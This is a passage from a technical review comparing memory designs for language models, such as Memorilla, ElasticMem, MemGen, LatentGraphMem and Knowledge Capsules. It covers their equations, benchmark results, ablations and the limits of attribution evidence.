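S' = S + Attn(LayerNorm(S), LayerNorm(Z))

S = S' + FFN(LayerNorm(S'))

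and finally:

M = LayerNorm(S) · W

S0 holds the 16 starting vectors. Attn(A, B) is the attention described earlier, but with queries from A and keys and values from B. LayerNorm rescales each vector to a standard size, and FFN is a small network that processes each slot separately. W is a learned matrix, and the 16 rows of M are the latent tokens.

The question is a single vector, so each slot gives it an attention weight of one in the first update. The update therefore adds the same vector to all 16 slots, and any difference between the slots afterward has to come from their learned starting values.

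The average book or film script in NarrativeQA has 1,420 chunks and 76,225 tokens. For a document of that size, the shapes are:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embed the document (once) | 1,420 chunks of text | 1,420 × 2,560 |
| Embed the question | The question's text | 1 × 2,560 |
| Update the slots with the question | 16 × 2,560 and 1 × 2,560 | 16 × 2,560 |
| Compute attention weights over the chunks | 16 × 2,560 and 1,420 × 2,560 | 16 × 1,420 in each of 8 parallel heads |
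| Update the slots with the document | Those weights and the store | 16 × 2,560 |
| Convert to the reader's input size | 16 × 2,560 | 16 × 4,096 |

The 16-by-1,420 table of weights replaces the top-k list in passage retrieval. Each slot spreads a total weight of one over the whole book, so no chunk is excluded entirely, but a slot that spreads its weight widely gets a blurred average. For the two documentaries, one slot might put most of its weight on chunk 12 and another on chunk 340. The design doesn't force this split, so it has to come from training.

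As the equations stand, the memory also contains no information about the order of the chunks, apart from any clues within the chunks. Swapping two chapters of a novel would leave the 16 vectors unchanged.

At two bytes per number, the store takes about 7 MB, while the reader's key-value cache for the same text would take about 11 GB. But the store is more than twenty times larger than the book as plain text, so this kind of memory shortens the reader's input without saving disk space.

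Training uses only the answers:

L = −Σ over i of log P(y(i) | M, question, earlier answer tokens)

Here y(i) is the i-th token of the correct answer. No labels mark which chunks matter. The error passes back through the frozen reader, Qwen3-8B, into the slots, the attention layers and W. Training has three stages. In the first, the reader paraphrases 1.98 million Wikipedia passages from the latent tokens alone. The second uses 1.34 million examples of reading comprehension, question answering and summarisation, and the third uses the training questions of the eight tests below. Fallahpour and colleagues then trained the module further on two of those tests, both about personalisation.

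### Results on eight tests

Three of the tests, FactKG, TriviaQA and NarrativeQA, have come up already. The task in PersonaMem-v2 and PersonalizationV4 is to give answers that suit a particular user, given more than a hundred of that user's past chats. The task in LaMP-4 is to write a headline in an author's style, and in LaMP-7 it is to reword a tweet in a user's style. PubMedQA has yes, no or maybe questions about medical abstracts whose conclusions have been removed. All methods use the same frozen reader.

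| Test and measure | No document | 50 chunks as text | Full text | Best other method | Memorilla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FactKG, accuracy | 66.0 | 78.4 | 80.4 | 80.4 (full text) | 84.3 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 36.0 | 55.6 | 52.6 | 56.6 (MemoRAG) | 57.0 |
| NarrativeQA, ROUGE-L | 10.7 | 17.2 | 18.0 | 20.5 (MemoRAG) | 19.3 |
| PubMedQA, accuracy | 21.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 69.0 (LLMLingua-2) | 59.0 |
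| PersonaMem-v2, accuracy | 25.6 | 26.7 | 27.9 | 30.9 (xRAG) | 44.6 |
| PersonalizationV4, accuracy | 58.3 | 65.8 | 59.1 | 67.9 (MemoRAG) | 66.7 |
| LaMP-4, ROUGE-L | 12.2 | 15.1 | 14.2 | 16.1 (xRAG) | 18.2 |
| LaMP-7, ROUGE-L | 43.1 | 43.8 | 43.7 | 46.8 (xRAG) | 48.4 |

Memorilla leads on five of the eight. On FactKG it beats full context by 3.9 points, or about 350 of 9,041 claims, which is too many to be luck. But FactKG suits Memorilla because its "document" is a list of separate facts. Each chunk is one triple of about 13 tokens, so each embedding of 2,560 numbers encodes only one fact. The list averages 1,727 tokens, which is short for any current model, so the test gives little evidence about long documents.

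On TriviaQA, Memorilla beat MemoRAG by two questions out of 500, which is better described as a tie, but it used only 16 document tokens per question compared with MemoRAG's 303. The reader answers 36% of the TriviaQA questions with no document, so an imprecise memory may be enough for questions where the reader's weights already contain part of the answer.

On PubMedQA, Memorilla scored 59% against 67% for the full text. The abstracts average 324 tokens, so compressing them gains almost nothing and risks losing the numbers that the answer depends on. But the test has only 100 questions. Fallahpour and colleagues report that Memorilla, 50-chunk retrieval or both answered 80 of them correctly. Of those, only retrieval was right on 21 and only Memorilla on 13, a split that could easily be chance.

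On NarrativeQA, MemoRAG scores higher on ROUGE-L, but Memorilla scores higher on F1, 16.6 to 15.0. MemoRAG gave the reader model 800 tokens of the original text. The paper's headline figure of 4,212 times compression is relative to full context, which averaged 67,385 tokens. None of these scores is high, so all of the methods would work poorly for someone who wants to know what happens in a novel.

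Memorilla's largest lead is on PersonaMem-v2, where it scores 19 points above the reader given no chats. Every method that supplies text stays within about three points of that baseline. Users rarely state their preferences in these chats, so searching for text that resembles the question mostly fails. In one example, a user asks which foods would boost their energy, and Memorilla's answer takes into account an iron deficiency the user mentioned in an old conversation. But Memorilla and xRAG were trained on questions from this test and the text methods weren't, so it is hard to credit the whole gap to memory.

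PersonalizationV4, which the team wrote, shows smaller differences between the methods. The reader scores 58.3% with no chats, while guessing among the five listed options would give 20%. The questions themselves contain a lot of information about the user. One begins its description of the user with "Considering Maya's welding expertise, love for base-building".

### Which questions each method answers

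On NarrativeQA, Fallahpour and colleagues sorted the questions by their first word and compared Memorilla with retrieving 50 chunks. Memorilla scored 7.0 ROUGE-L points higher on "how" questions and 4.9 points higher on "why" questions. Retrieval scored 3.5 points higher on "who" and 2.9 points higher on "which". They suggest that the answer to a "who" question is usually a name that appears word for word in some passage, while "why" and "how" questions need material from several places. They add that the question types also differ in answer length and in how common the names are, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

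Fallahpour and colleagues list the loss of details such as names among the system's limits. This loss fits the way the latent tokens are made, because training an embedding model to match texts by meaning rewards keeping what a passage is about more than keeping an exact surname. The researchers suggest training an embedding model specially for compression.

On FactKG, they also sorted some claims by how many facts they combine:

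| Facts combined | Claims | 50 chunks as text | Memorilla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,058 | 78.7 | 89.2 |
| 2 | 1,126 | 66.9 | 87.4 |
| 3 | 731 | 61.7 | 80.8 |
| 4 | 456 | 51.8 | 85.8 |

With four facts, retrieval is barely better than chance, partly because nearly three-quarters of FactKG's claims come with more than 50 chunks, so retrieval can miss a fact the claim needs. The reader also tends to label claims false when uncertain.

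These four groups contain only 3,371 of the 9,041 claims. The overall scores imply that retrieval got about 85% of the other 5,670 claims right and Memorilla about 83%, so Memorilla's whole advantage over retrieval on FactKG comes from the claims in this table.

The two methods make different mistakes on every test. The percentages below are calculated from the scores and the share of questions that at least one method got right. For NarrativeQA, an answer counts as right if its ROUGE-L is at least 0.20.

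| Test | Only Memorilla right | Only retrieval right | Both right | Neither right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FactKG | 15.9 | 10.0 | 68.4 | 5.7 |
| TriviaQA | 18.6 | 17.2 | 38.4 | 25.8 |
| NarrativeQA | 22.2 | 16.4 | 15.7 | 45.7 |
| PubMedQA | 13.0 | 21.0 | 46.0 | 20.0 |
| PersonaMem-v2 | 27.1 | 9.2 | 17.5 | 46.2 |
| PersonalizationV4 | 14.6 | 13.8 | 52.0 | 19.6 |

On TriviaQA, the two methods have almost the same overall accuracy, but more than a sixth of the questions are answered correctly only by the first, and more than a sixth only by the second. Always choosing the correct answer when either method gives it would raise accuracy from 57% to 74%.

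No such judge exists, and the FactKG row shows why the potential gain is easy to overstate. On true-or-false claims, at least one of two random guessers will be right about 75% of the time, but combining their guesses can't produce a system that is 75% accurate. The natural test would be to give the reader both the latent tokens and a few retrieved passages, as Han and colleagues did with a graph and plain retrieval. Fallahpour and colleagues propose this test as future work but didn't run it.

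### What the question adds

To see which parts of the design matter, Fallahpour and colleagues trained seven ways of making 16 latent tokens from the same embeddings, this time with a reader of four billion weights. On PersonaMem-v2 the accuracies were:

| How the 16 tokens are made | Uses the question | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average all chunks into one vector and copy it 16 times | No | 28.9 |
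| Split the chunks into 16 groups and average each group | No | 29.7 |
| The same, with as many trained weights as Memorilla | No | 31.1 |
| Take the 16 chunks closest to the question, with as many weights | To select | 33.9 |
| Slots that attend to all chunks but never to the question | No | 34.7 |
| Q-Former, which mixes the slots with the question before they attend to the chunks | Yes | 43.3 |
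| Memorilla | Yes | 44.0 |

Slots that read every chunk without the question score 34.7, and adding the question raises that by about nine points, which is the most direct evidence for waiting until the question is known. Extra weights don't make up for leaving out the question, since the variant without it has 269 million and Memorilla has 190 million. Choosing the 16 chunks nearest to the question is not enough either.

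How the question enters seems to matter much less. Q-Former, an older design for connecting image models to language models, is within a point of Memorilla here. The gap is larger on FactKG, where Q-Former scores 80.5, Memorilla 82.6, and the variant without the question 78.7. Replacing the stored embeddings with random noise lowered Memorilla's FactKG score by 5.9 points, so the memory does use the document.

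More latent tokens didn't consistently help. When Fallahpour and colleagues retrained the module from scratch with 128 tokens instead of 16, scores on four of the eight tests changed by less than a point, and both personalisation scores fell. An embedding model twice the size also made little difference. Scores changed by at most 1.3 points, except on PubMedQA, where the three-point gain amounts to three questions.

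On an H100 chip, the module takes about two milliseconds to read the store, whether it holds one chunk or 512. Embedding 512 chunks of 250 tokens takes 2.6 seconds and is done only once. With a single chunk, Memorilla answers no faster than the reader does from the full text. The large speed-up at 512 chunks depends partly on the software, because the timing used a basic program rather than one built for serving many users. The team didn't time passage retrieval, which would be closer in speed because the reader would process only 12,500 tokens even with 50 chunks of this size.

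### One token per piece of evidence

Memorilla blends all the chunks together. A more conservative design keeps a separate latent token for each item and uses the question to select which tokens the reader gets. *One Token per Multimodal Evidence* (Zheng, Meng and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents such a system, called Latent Memory. It resembles xRAG, but it can pass several items to the reader, and its vectors come from a compressor trained for the purpose instead of a ready-made search model.

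The compressor is a language model with one billion weights. It reads one item, such as a sentence with the title of its article, followed by a special marker. Its final hidden vector at that marker becomes the item's latent token, z. A small network maps z into a space used for search, and a matrix maps z into the reader's input space. The system embeds the question, selects the k items with the largest inner product with it, and feeds their input-space tokens to the frozen reader.

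One vector therefore has to serve for both searching and answering. The training adds three losses together:

- A reconstruction loss, which is small when a separate small model can rewrite the original sentence from z.
- A contrastive loss, which pulls the question's vector towards the items that support the answer and away from other items.
- A distillation loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reader's predictions with the original sentences and with the latent tokens.

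For a question with a set P of supporting items and a set N of others, the contrastive loss is

L_con = −(1/|P|) Σ over j in P of log [ exp(q · z(j)/τ) / Σ over i in P and N of exp(q · z(i)/τ) ]

where q and z are the vectors in the search space and τ controls how sharply the loss punishes near misses. Training needs to know which items support each answer, a kind of label that Memorilla does without.

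The table compares five latent tokens with five sentences chosen by an embedding model with 0.6 billion weights. The reader is Llama 3 8B. The compressor was trained only on HotpotQA.

| Test | Text: relevant items found | Text: F1 | Latent: relevant items found | Latent: F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 70.1% | 54.5 | 87.1% | 48.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 64.3% | 38.6 | 74.2% | 36.7 |
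| MuSiQue | 34.8% | 24.7 | 30.1% | 19.2 |

On HotpotQA, the latent system finds the right sentences far more often but still answers worse. The drop in answer quality must come from compressing a sentence of about 38 tokens into one vector, or from how the reader uses that vector. Some of the system's retrieval advantage comes from training on HotpotQA. When Zheng and colleagues also trained the rival embedding model on HotpotQA, in a set-up with a different reader, it found 80.5% of the relevant items, compared with 86.6% for the latent system.

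With eight tokens per item instead of one, the average F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue rose from 28.0 to 32.5, just above the 31.7 of the text version. The prompts were about half as long as the text version's, at 106 tokens against 219, including the question. The label "one token" slightly understates the length of each item. The reported prompt lengths grow by nine tokens for each extra item, so about eight ordinary tokens seem to accompany each latent one.

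The method works better for images, because the image model LLaVA-1.5 turns each picture into 576 tokens. On picture questions from WebQA, a set that mixes images and text, five latent tokens gave an F1 of 69.4 with prompts of 82 tokens. The best rival search method, which passed on the images themselves, got 53.0 with 1,885 tokens. On WebQA's text questions, the same rival did better, with 48.6 against 30.7 for latent tokens. Latent tokens could therefore greatly shorten prompts for a scanned report full of photographs. Zheng and colleagues point out that only images take less space to store this way, because a single latent vector is usually larger than the sentence it replaces. They also warn that separate tokens may lose structure that spans items, such as the rows and columns of a table.

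### Giving each item its own share

A fixed number of tokens per item is wasteful if one retrieved chunk has the answer and nine are only on the same topic. *ElasticMem* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained network to set the number of latent tokens for each item, from 0 to 20.

ElasticMem runs each chunk through the base language model once and keeps the last 20 internal vectors. The last one also serves as the chunk's search key. When a question arrives, the reader writes one extra token, and the system compares the internal vector at that token with all the keys. It retrieves a set number of chunks (20 on LoCoMo). A small network then processes all the retrieved chunks together, with their similarity scores and ranks, and assigns each a number b, which can be 0. Another small network converts the last b stored vectors of each chunk, and the reader receives the result.

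Feng and colleagues train the system with reinforcement learning because search results and token counts are discrete choices, which error signals can't pass through. For each training question, the system makes several attempts with different choices, and training makes the choices that led to correct answers more likely. The same training also adjusts a small set of weights added to the reader (LoRA), so the reader is not strictly frozen.

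ElasticMem, with a 7-billion-parameter reader, correctly answered 83.2% of 697 questions about chat histories from LoCoMo, LongMemEval and two versions of PersonaMem. The best of ten other memory systems got 66.8%. ElasticMem used 443 tokens per question, and that system used 291. The questions are multiple choice, so these scores aren't comparable with LatentPress's on LongMemEval.

Some of the lead comes from training the reader. A version with text memory and the same kind of training got 65.0% on LoCoMo, or 68.2% with more added weights, while the full ElasticMem got 84.1%. That leaves a lead of about 16 points to attribute to the latent design as a whole. In one example, the question was how meditation helped someone to study. The network gave few tokens to the top-ranked chunks, which were about group projects and studying with friends, and more to lower-ranked ones that linked meditation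 to stress and poor sleep to concentration. Such examples are suggestive, but the team chose them.

### Memory that forms during the answer

All of these systems consult the memory before the reader starts to write, but a multi-hop question may require consulting it again later. For example, if a question asks where the composer of *Walking with Cavemen* was born, the most useful time to consult the memory is just after the reader has identified the composer.

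Fallahpour and colleagues tried a version of this on TextWorld, a text adventure game in which a model explores rooms to complete a quest. Memorilla forms eight new latent tokens after every move from embeddings of the earlier moves, while the full history also stays in the prompt as text. The model finished 15 of 40 test games in at least one of three attempts, compared with 10 without the latent tokens. The tokens can't add information that the text lacks, so they must help by pointing the model to the relevant part of its history. An untrained memory module made the results slightly worse than no memory.

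MemGen goes further and adds memory in the middle of a sentence. Zhang, Fu and Yan (2025), in *MemGen*, attach two small sets of added weights to a frozen model. One of them, the trigger, computes a probability from the internal vectors of everything written so far:

p(j) = σ(Trigger(h(1), ..., h(j−1)))

Here h(i) is the internal vector at token i, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. To save time, the system computes p(j) only at punctuation marks, then calls the memory with that probability. If it does, the other component, the weaver, turns the same internal vectors into latent tokens, usually two, four or eight. The system places these in front of the existing vectors, and the frozen model continues writing.

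A trigger rewarded only for right answers might call the memory at every comma, so Zhang, Fu and Yan subtract a penalty from the reward for each call. Because the penalty depends on how often the more successful attempts call the memory, training discourages only calls beyond that rate.

Unlike the other designs, MemGen has no store of documents by default. Its weaver produces latent tokens from what it learned in training, such as how to format an answer or plan a search. A system like Mem0 could supply text for the weaver to combine with the model's internal vectors, but the main experiments don't depend on this. With the frozen Qwen3-8B, the best version of MemGen raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 52.2% to 80.7% and on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 79.8% to 88.2%. Training the model's own weights with the same kind of reinforcement learning reached 76.2% on TriviaQA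 and 83.5% on MATH. The latent tokens are unreadable, and decoding them into words gave strings that often shared endings such as "_check".

These tests cover trivia, mathematics, science, coding and simulated household tasks, and none involves a long document. The closest evidence is from Feng and colleagues, who retrained MemGen on LoCoMo's chat histories, where it got 68% right. The text memories they tested without training on the task, such as Mem0 and A-Mem, got at most 42%. The text version whose reader was trained on the task scored between 65% and 68%, about the same as MemGen.

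## Storing a graph as vectors and reading it as text

People can't read MemGen's latent tokens, so they can't check them when they doubt an answer. They can read a graph of facts, but systems that gave the answering model only extracted facts mostly did worse than plain retrieval. LatentGraphMem (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) is designed to combine the strengths of both by searching the facts as vectors, then giving the answering model a short list of them as text.

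### How LatentGraphMem builds and searches its graph

The system uses two small models, a builder and a retriever, alongside the frozen reader. Both are versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, and training changes only a small set of weights added to each.

The builder reads the document in chunks of 1,024 tokens. Consecutive chunks overlap by 128 tokens, which makes it less likely that a chunk boundary splits a fact. The builder extracts up to 32 triples from each chunk. The system keeps at most 150 for the whole document and represents each one by a vector.

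When a question arrives, the retriever scores the vectors against it and selects the best 30 triples:

s(i) = f(z(i), question)

R = the 30 triples with the largest s(i)

answer = Reader(R written out in words, question)

Here z(i) is the vector of triple i and f is a learned scoring function. If a triple takes about 13 tokens, as in FactKG, the reader budget is about 400 tokens regardless of document length.

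HippoRAG 2 uses its triples only to find passages of the original text, whereas LatentGraphMem gives the reader model only triples. This is risky, since a graph system that Han and colleagues tested became much less accurate without its source text. The best argument for this design is that LatentGraphMem trains its graph builder for the task, while Han and colleagues prompted a general model.

### Training through a hard choice

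Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained the two models on 20,800 questions from TriviaQA, QuALITY and QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers. The frozen reader tries to answer each question from the triples, and training favours changes that make the correct answer more probable. Because the reader takes in text, the system has to write out the graph in words during training. In normal use it writes out only the selected triples.

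Selecting exactly 30 triples makes training difficult. Suppose the triple with the 1993 release date of *Life in the Freezer* ranks 45th. If a small change in the weights moves it up to 40th, the reader still doesn't receive it and the answer stays the same. The error signal is therefore zero, so training doesn't reinforce the change even though it improved the ranking.

Memorilla avoids this problem by giving every chunk some weight, and ElasticMem uses reinforcement learning. A common method that keeps the hard choice is the straight-through estimator. It gives each triple a switch m(i) and a smooth substitute p(i):

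m(i) = 1 if triple i is in R, otherwise 0

p(i) = σ((s(i) − c)/τ)

Here c is the cut-off score, τ controls how gradual the substitute is, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reader's input uses m(i), so a selected triple enters as ordinary text. Backpropagation treats m(i) as if it were p(i), which varies smoothly with the score. Training then raises the score of a triple that helped the reader. The gradient is approximate because the reader never processed a partly selected triple, but in practice it often points in a useful direction.

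### Accuracy with the small reader

The tests use HotpotQA, NarrativeQA and WikiHop, none of which the system trained on. With Qwen2.5-1.5B as the reader, the accuracies (%) were:

| What the reader used | HotpotQA | NarrativeQA | WikiHop | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LatentGraphMem | 86.60 | 45.50 | 36.13 | 56.08 |
| Full text | 80.20 | 41.50 | 34.63 | 52.11 |
| MemGen | 57.10 | 42.63 | 32.37 | 44.03 |
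| Mem0 | 63.80 | 1.12 | 11.63 | 25.52 |
| A-Mem | 46.60 | 15.62 | 12.12 | 24.78 |
| PREMem, which reasons over memories before storing them | 49.70 | 10.37 | 10.13 | 23.40 |
| THEANINE, which links memories in a timeline | 19.40 | 2.25 | 10.25 | 10.63 |
| Plain retrieval | 14.60 | 4.50 | 1.50 | 6.87 |

Using LatentGraphMem gives 64 more correct answers than using the full text on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, 32 more on 800 from NarrativeQA, and 12 more on 800 from WikiHop, though the WikiHop gap could be luck. LatentGraphMem also came out ahead on average with reader models of three and eight billion weights. But the test documents are short, some rival scores look too low to represent those methods fairly, and MemGen leads on ROUGE-L.

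A list of triples can't contain more information than the text it came from, so added information can't explain the gain over the full text. On HotpotQA, the list may help by putting facts from different articles next to each other. It may also help the model answer in the right form, because the object of a triple is usually a short phrase of the kind these tests accept.

The systems that store their memories as text did worst on NarrativeQA, where Mem0 answered only 1% of the questions correctly. Zhang, Yang and colleagues think errors in extraction and retrieval matter far more than how well the reader uses the facts. Mem0 did no better with a larger reader, scoring 0.5% with Qwen3-8B.

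### What each part contributes

To test the design, Zhang, Yang and colleagues ran three reduced versions:

- One gave the reader the whole graph instead of 30 selected triples, and accuracy fell.
- One replaced the trained retriever with breadth-first search, which starts at one point in the graph and adds neighbours in widening circles. This brought in many irrelevant triples.
- One built and searched the graph entirely as text, without vectors. It did better than the breadth-first version but worse than the full system.

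Since losing the trained retriever hurt more than losing the vectors, most of the benefit seems to come from learning what to select.

The retriever's selection is easier because the documents are short. An average NarrativeQA input has 965 tokens and fits in one chunk, so the builder extracts at most 32 triples and the retriever selects 30 of them. An average HotpotQA or WikiHop input makes two chunks, which yield at most 64 triples.

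Zhang, Yang and colleagues varied the cap on stored triples around its default of 150. Accuracy kept rising with a larger cap on WikiHop, which they attribute to its long lists of candidate answers, but levelled off or fell slightly above 150 on HotpotQA and NarrativeQA. The cap can only remove triples from documents with at least five chunks, or about 3,700 tokens, so these effects must come from inputs much longer than the average.

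The timing test did use longer inputs. It measured the average time in seconds over 100 samples at each length, with 1.5-billion-weight models:

| Input length (tokens) | LatentGraphMem | MemGen | A-Mem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6,000 | 12.47 | 10.59 | 20.00 |
| 7,000 | 13.42 | 11.15 | 17.48 |
| 8,000 | 12.84 | 15.52 | 16.50 |
| 9,000 | 13.43 | 10.86 | 44.65 |
| 10,000 | 13.78 | 8.95 | 41.90 |

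LatentGraphMem's time rose by only a tenth as the input grew by two-thirds, while A-Mem's more than doubled. MemGen was faster at four of the five lengths. The paper doesn't separate the time for answering from the time for building the graph, which is needed only once per document. The test also leaves out a reader with the full text, the obvious comparison at 10,000 tokens.

### A cap of 150 facts in a long document

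LatentGraphMem is meant for long inputs, but it keeps at most 150 triples. Each chunk after the first adds 896 new tokens, so a document of 100,000 tokens makes 112 chunks. At 32 triples per chunk, the builder could extract up to 3,584 triples. Keeping 150 of them retains about 4%, or one triple for every 670 tokens, which is roughly a page and a half of print.

The system has to discard the rest before anyone asks a question. If it kept triples at random, both release dates would survive in about one document out of 575. The builder is trained, so it should do much better than chance, but it has to choose triples without the question, which here is about two documentaries in a text that is mostly about other things. It also had to discard a smaller share in training, where an average TriviaQA document makes 21 chunks and at most 672 triples, so the cap keeps more than a fifth of them.

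Raising the cap would probably add little computation, since the reader would still get 30 triples, but it would make the retriever's search harder. No published test shows how well the retriever copes with thousands of triples. HippoRAG, by comparison, stored every triple it extracted from MuSiQue, more than 100,000.

### What a readable list lets a person check

Zhang, Yang and colleagues compare three systems on the documentary question. A-Mem retrieved the 2003 date of *Walking with Cavemen* but not the date of *Life in the Freezer*, and answered wrongly. MemGen also answered wrongly and provided no evidence to inspect. LatentGraphMem retrieved both dates and answered correctly.

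They chose this example, so it is weak evidence of how often each system fails, but it does show why a readable memory is useful. A person can see from A-Mem's output that one date is missing and that the answer was a guess. If both dates are in the list and the reader still picks *Walking with Cavemen*, the reader made the mistake. With MemGen, a person can't tell whether a date was missing or the reader made a mistake.

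A reader can't tell from the list why a date is missing. The builder may have overlooked it, the cap may have removed it, or the retriever may have ranked it 31st. *TRIAGE* (2026) similarly criticizes GraphRAG, LightRAG and PathRAG because their extraction or retrieval failures go unnoticed until they produce a wrong answer.

The list also doesn't show whether a triple matches the document. If a builder misreads 1993 as 1998, the resulting triple looks as convincing as a correct one. The error rate depends on the task and on who checks the triples. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) found problems in only 2.4% of 6,014 triples that a language model had extracted for research questions. About 1.5% of the triples stated something related to the evidence but not directly in it, 0.65% had no basis in it, and 0.27% distorted its meaning, for example by reversing cause and effect.

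The error rate was much higher in *Beyond Chunk-Local Extraction* (2026), where a model extracts facts that span several chunks. A second model judged that 84.35% of the triples were correct and that 81.54% cited a supporting chunk. Its judgements agreed well with human judgements on a sample of 100. *GraphMERT* (2025) reports low factual scores for triples that Qwen3-32B, a much larger model than LatentGraphMem's builder, extracted from medical texts.

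If errors are independent and 2.4% of triples are wrong, a list of 30 triples has about an even chance of containing at least one error. At the 15.65% rate implied by the other test, it would contain four or five errors on average. For the documentaries, only two triples matter, and both would be right 95% of the time at the lower rate and 71% at the higher one.

Nobody has measured the error rate of LatentGraphMem's builder. Its training rewards triples that help the reader answer, which aren't necessarily accurate. A person still has to go back to the original text to check a date.

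### Facts that a model selects and facts that it writes

*MemAdapter* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same first author, makes the list harder to trust because it replaces the selection step with a model that writes the triples itself. The system first converts the memory, whatever its form, into a vector of 1,536 numbers. A version of Qwen2.5-1.5B then writes a small graph from that vector and the question. This model learns to imitate a larger one, whose answers are restricted to triples from the full graph.

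MemAdapter's smaller model has no such restriction, so it can write a triple that is in neither the memory nor the document. If LatentGraphMem lists the 1993 date, the builder extracted it, but MemAdapter could have generated the date without a source. MemAdapter's advantage is that it works with different kinds of memory, and adapting it to a new kind takes about 13 minutes on a single chip.

The same caution applies to turning latent tokens back into text. Ke, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, compress a user's chat history into 16 latent tokens using a graph whose links change with the question. During training, the model must also reconstruct the supporting evidence in words from those tokens. This task contributed more to accuracy than any other part of the training, probably because it stops the model from ignoring the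 tokens. It could also give people a way to read the tokens, but the text would include anything the model fills in from its own knowledge. Ke and colleagues also train the answering model, so it isn't frozen.

### Did the reader use the facts?

Even a correct and complete list doesn't prove that the reader relied on it, because the reader may already have learned the dates in training. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that when a document overlaps with the model's training data, an answer taken from the document can look identical to one recalled from training.

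Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the cited document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, apparently because the model arrived at an answer first and then found a document that agreed with it.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether retrieved passages affected a model's answer by replacing a value, usually a date, everywhere it occurred in the passages and asking the question again. The model had used the passages if its answer changed to the false value, and had answered from its own memory if it kept the original.

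Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers came from memory, depending on the model. The rate was 6.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, LatentGraphMem's smallest reader, and 13.3% for Qwen2.5-14B. It was also higher when the false date was less plausible. With Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years from the true one and 16.3% when it was more than a century away. These rates are for ordinary passages, and nobody has run the test on LatentGraphMem.

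Checking whether the evidence supports the answer doesn't detect the problem. Abbas and colleagues tried a model built to judge whether one text implies another, and it did no better than chance at separating the two groups of answers. *Learning Efficient and Generalizable Graph Retriever for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether answers were based on the retrieved triples, and at least 90% of the answers by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini passed. That result is more reassuring, but a judge that sees a triple and a matching answer can't tell whether the model needed the triple.

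A readable list makes the better test easy. Someone could change 1993 to 2010 in the triple for *Life in the Freezer* and ask the question again. A reader that uses the list should then answer *Walking with Cavemen*. Changing 1993 to 1985 would test nothing, because the order would stay the same. *CUE-R* (2026) similarly removes, replaces or duplicates one piece of evidence at a time, and *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) alters parts of a knowledge graph. Nobody can edit a single date in MemGen's latent tokens this way.

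### Knowledge Capsules: a readable store that enters as vectors

*Knowledge Capsules* (Ju, Weng and colleagues, April 2026) describes the reverse arrangement, which stores readable triples and passes the selected ones to the model as keys and values. Each capsule is a triple plus a pointer to the sentence it came from, so a person can check the 1993 date by opening that sentence.

The system turns each triple into a short sentence, such as "*Life in the Freezer* came out in 1993", runs it through the frozen model once, and saves the keys and values that each layer computes. It does the same for a sentence that introduces each entity, such as "*Life in the Freezer* is a documentary", and none of these steps requires training.

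When a question arrives, the system finds an entity in it, follows relevant links from there through the graph, and ranks the triples by how well their source sentences match the question. It loads the saved keys and values for the best ones and places them in front of those computed from the prompt:

K = [K(stored triples); K(prompt)]

V = [V(stored triples); V(prompt)]

This happens at selected layers. The prompt contains the question and the source sentences, so the model gets each fact both as text and as the vectors of a shorter restatement.

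These vectors are what the model would have computed if it had read the short sentence by itself, so what the paper calls memory-level integration amounts to caching text. This saves processing the sentence again but doesn't compress it as Cartridges or LatentPress would. The algorithm also starts from a single entity, so for the documentary question it would have to reach the second series through links from the first, and those links may not exist.

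Ju and colleagues tested two frozen readers on Natural Questions (100 questions), HotpotQA (120) and MedHopQA (342), a set about drug interactions in which the answer is a drug's database code. The figures are the percentages of exact matches:

| Reader and test | No documents | Plain retrieval | Sentences found through the graph | Retrieved sentences as vectors | Knowledge Capsules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
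| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 20.0 | 41.0 | 44.0 | 14.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 16.7 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 15.8 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MedHopQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.3 | 0.0 | 75.4 |
| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 34.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 | 17.0 | 67.0 |
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 30.8 | 36.7 | 38.3 | 16.7 | 40.8 |
| Mistral 7B, MedHopQA | 0.0 | 0.3 | 13.5 | 0.6 | 33.3 |

Most of the improvement over plain retrieval comes from finding better sentences through the graph. With the vectors added, Qwen answers one more question correctly out of 120 on HotpotQA and four more out of 342 on MedHopQA. Mistral on MedHopQA is the exception, with 68 more correct answers. The zeros on that test are mostly due to answers in the wrong format.

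Even the large gain doesn't show that vectors work better than words. The version without vectors lacked the short restatements altogether, so the extra content could explain the difference. A fair comparison would put those restatements in the prompt as text, which Ju and colleagues didn't try. Their ablation also leaves the graph's effect unclear, because the scores supposed to be for the system without its graph are the same as those for plain retrieval, which has neither the graph nor the vectors.

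On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, both readers did worse with retrieved sentences given as vectors than with no documents. On MedHopQA, both scores were close to zero. The paper's claims about hallucination are weaker still. Ju and colleagues report that their system's 22.2% beats all four alternatives on one measure based on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The alternatives scored 3.2%, 15.6%, 27.6% and 35.6%, so their system ranks third of five whether higher or lower is better.

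### Combining vectors with a few readable facts

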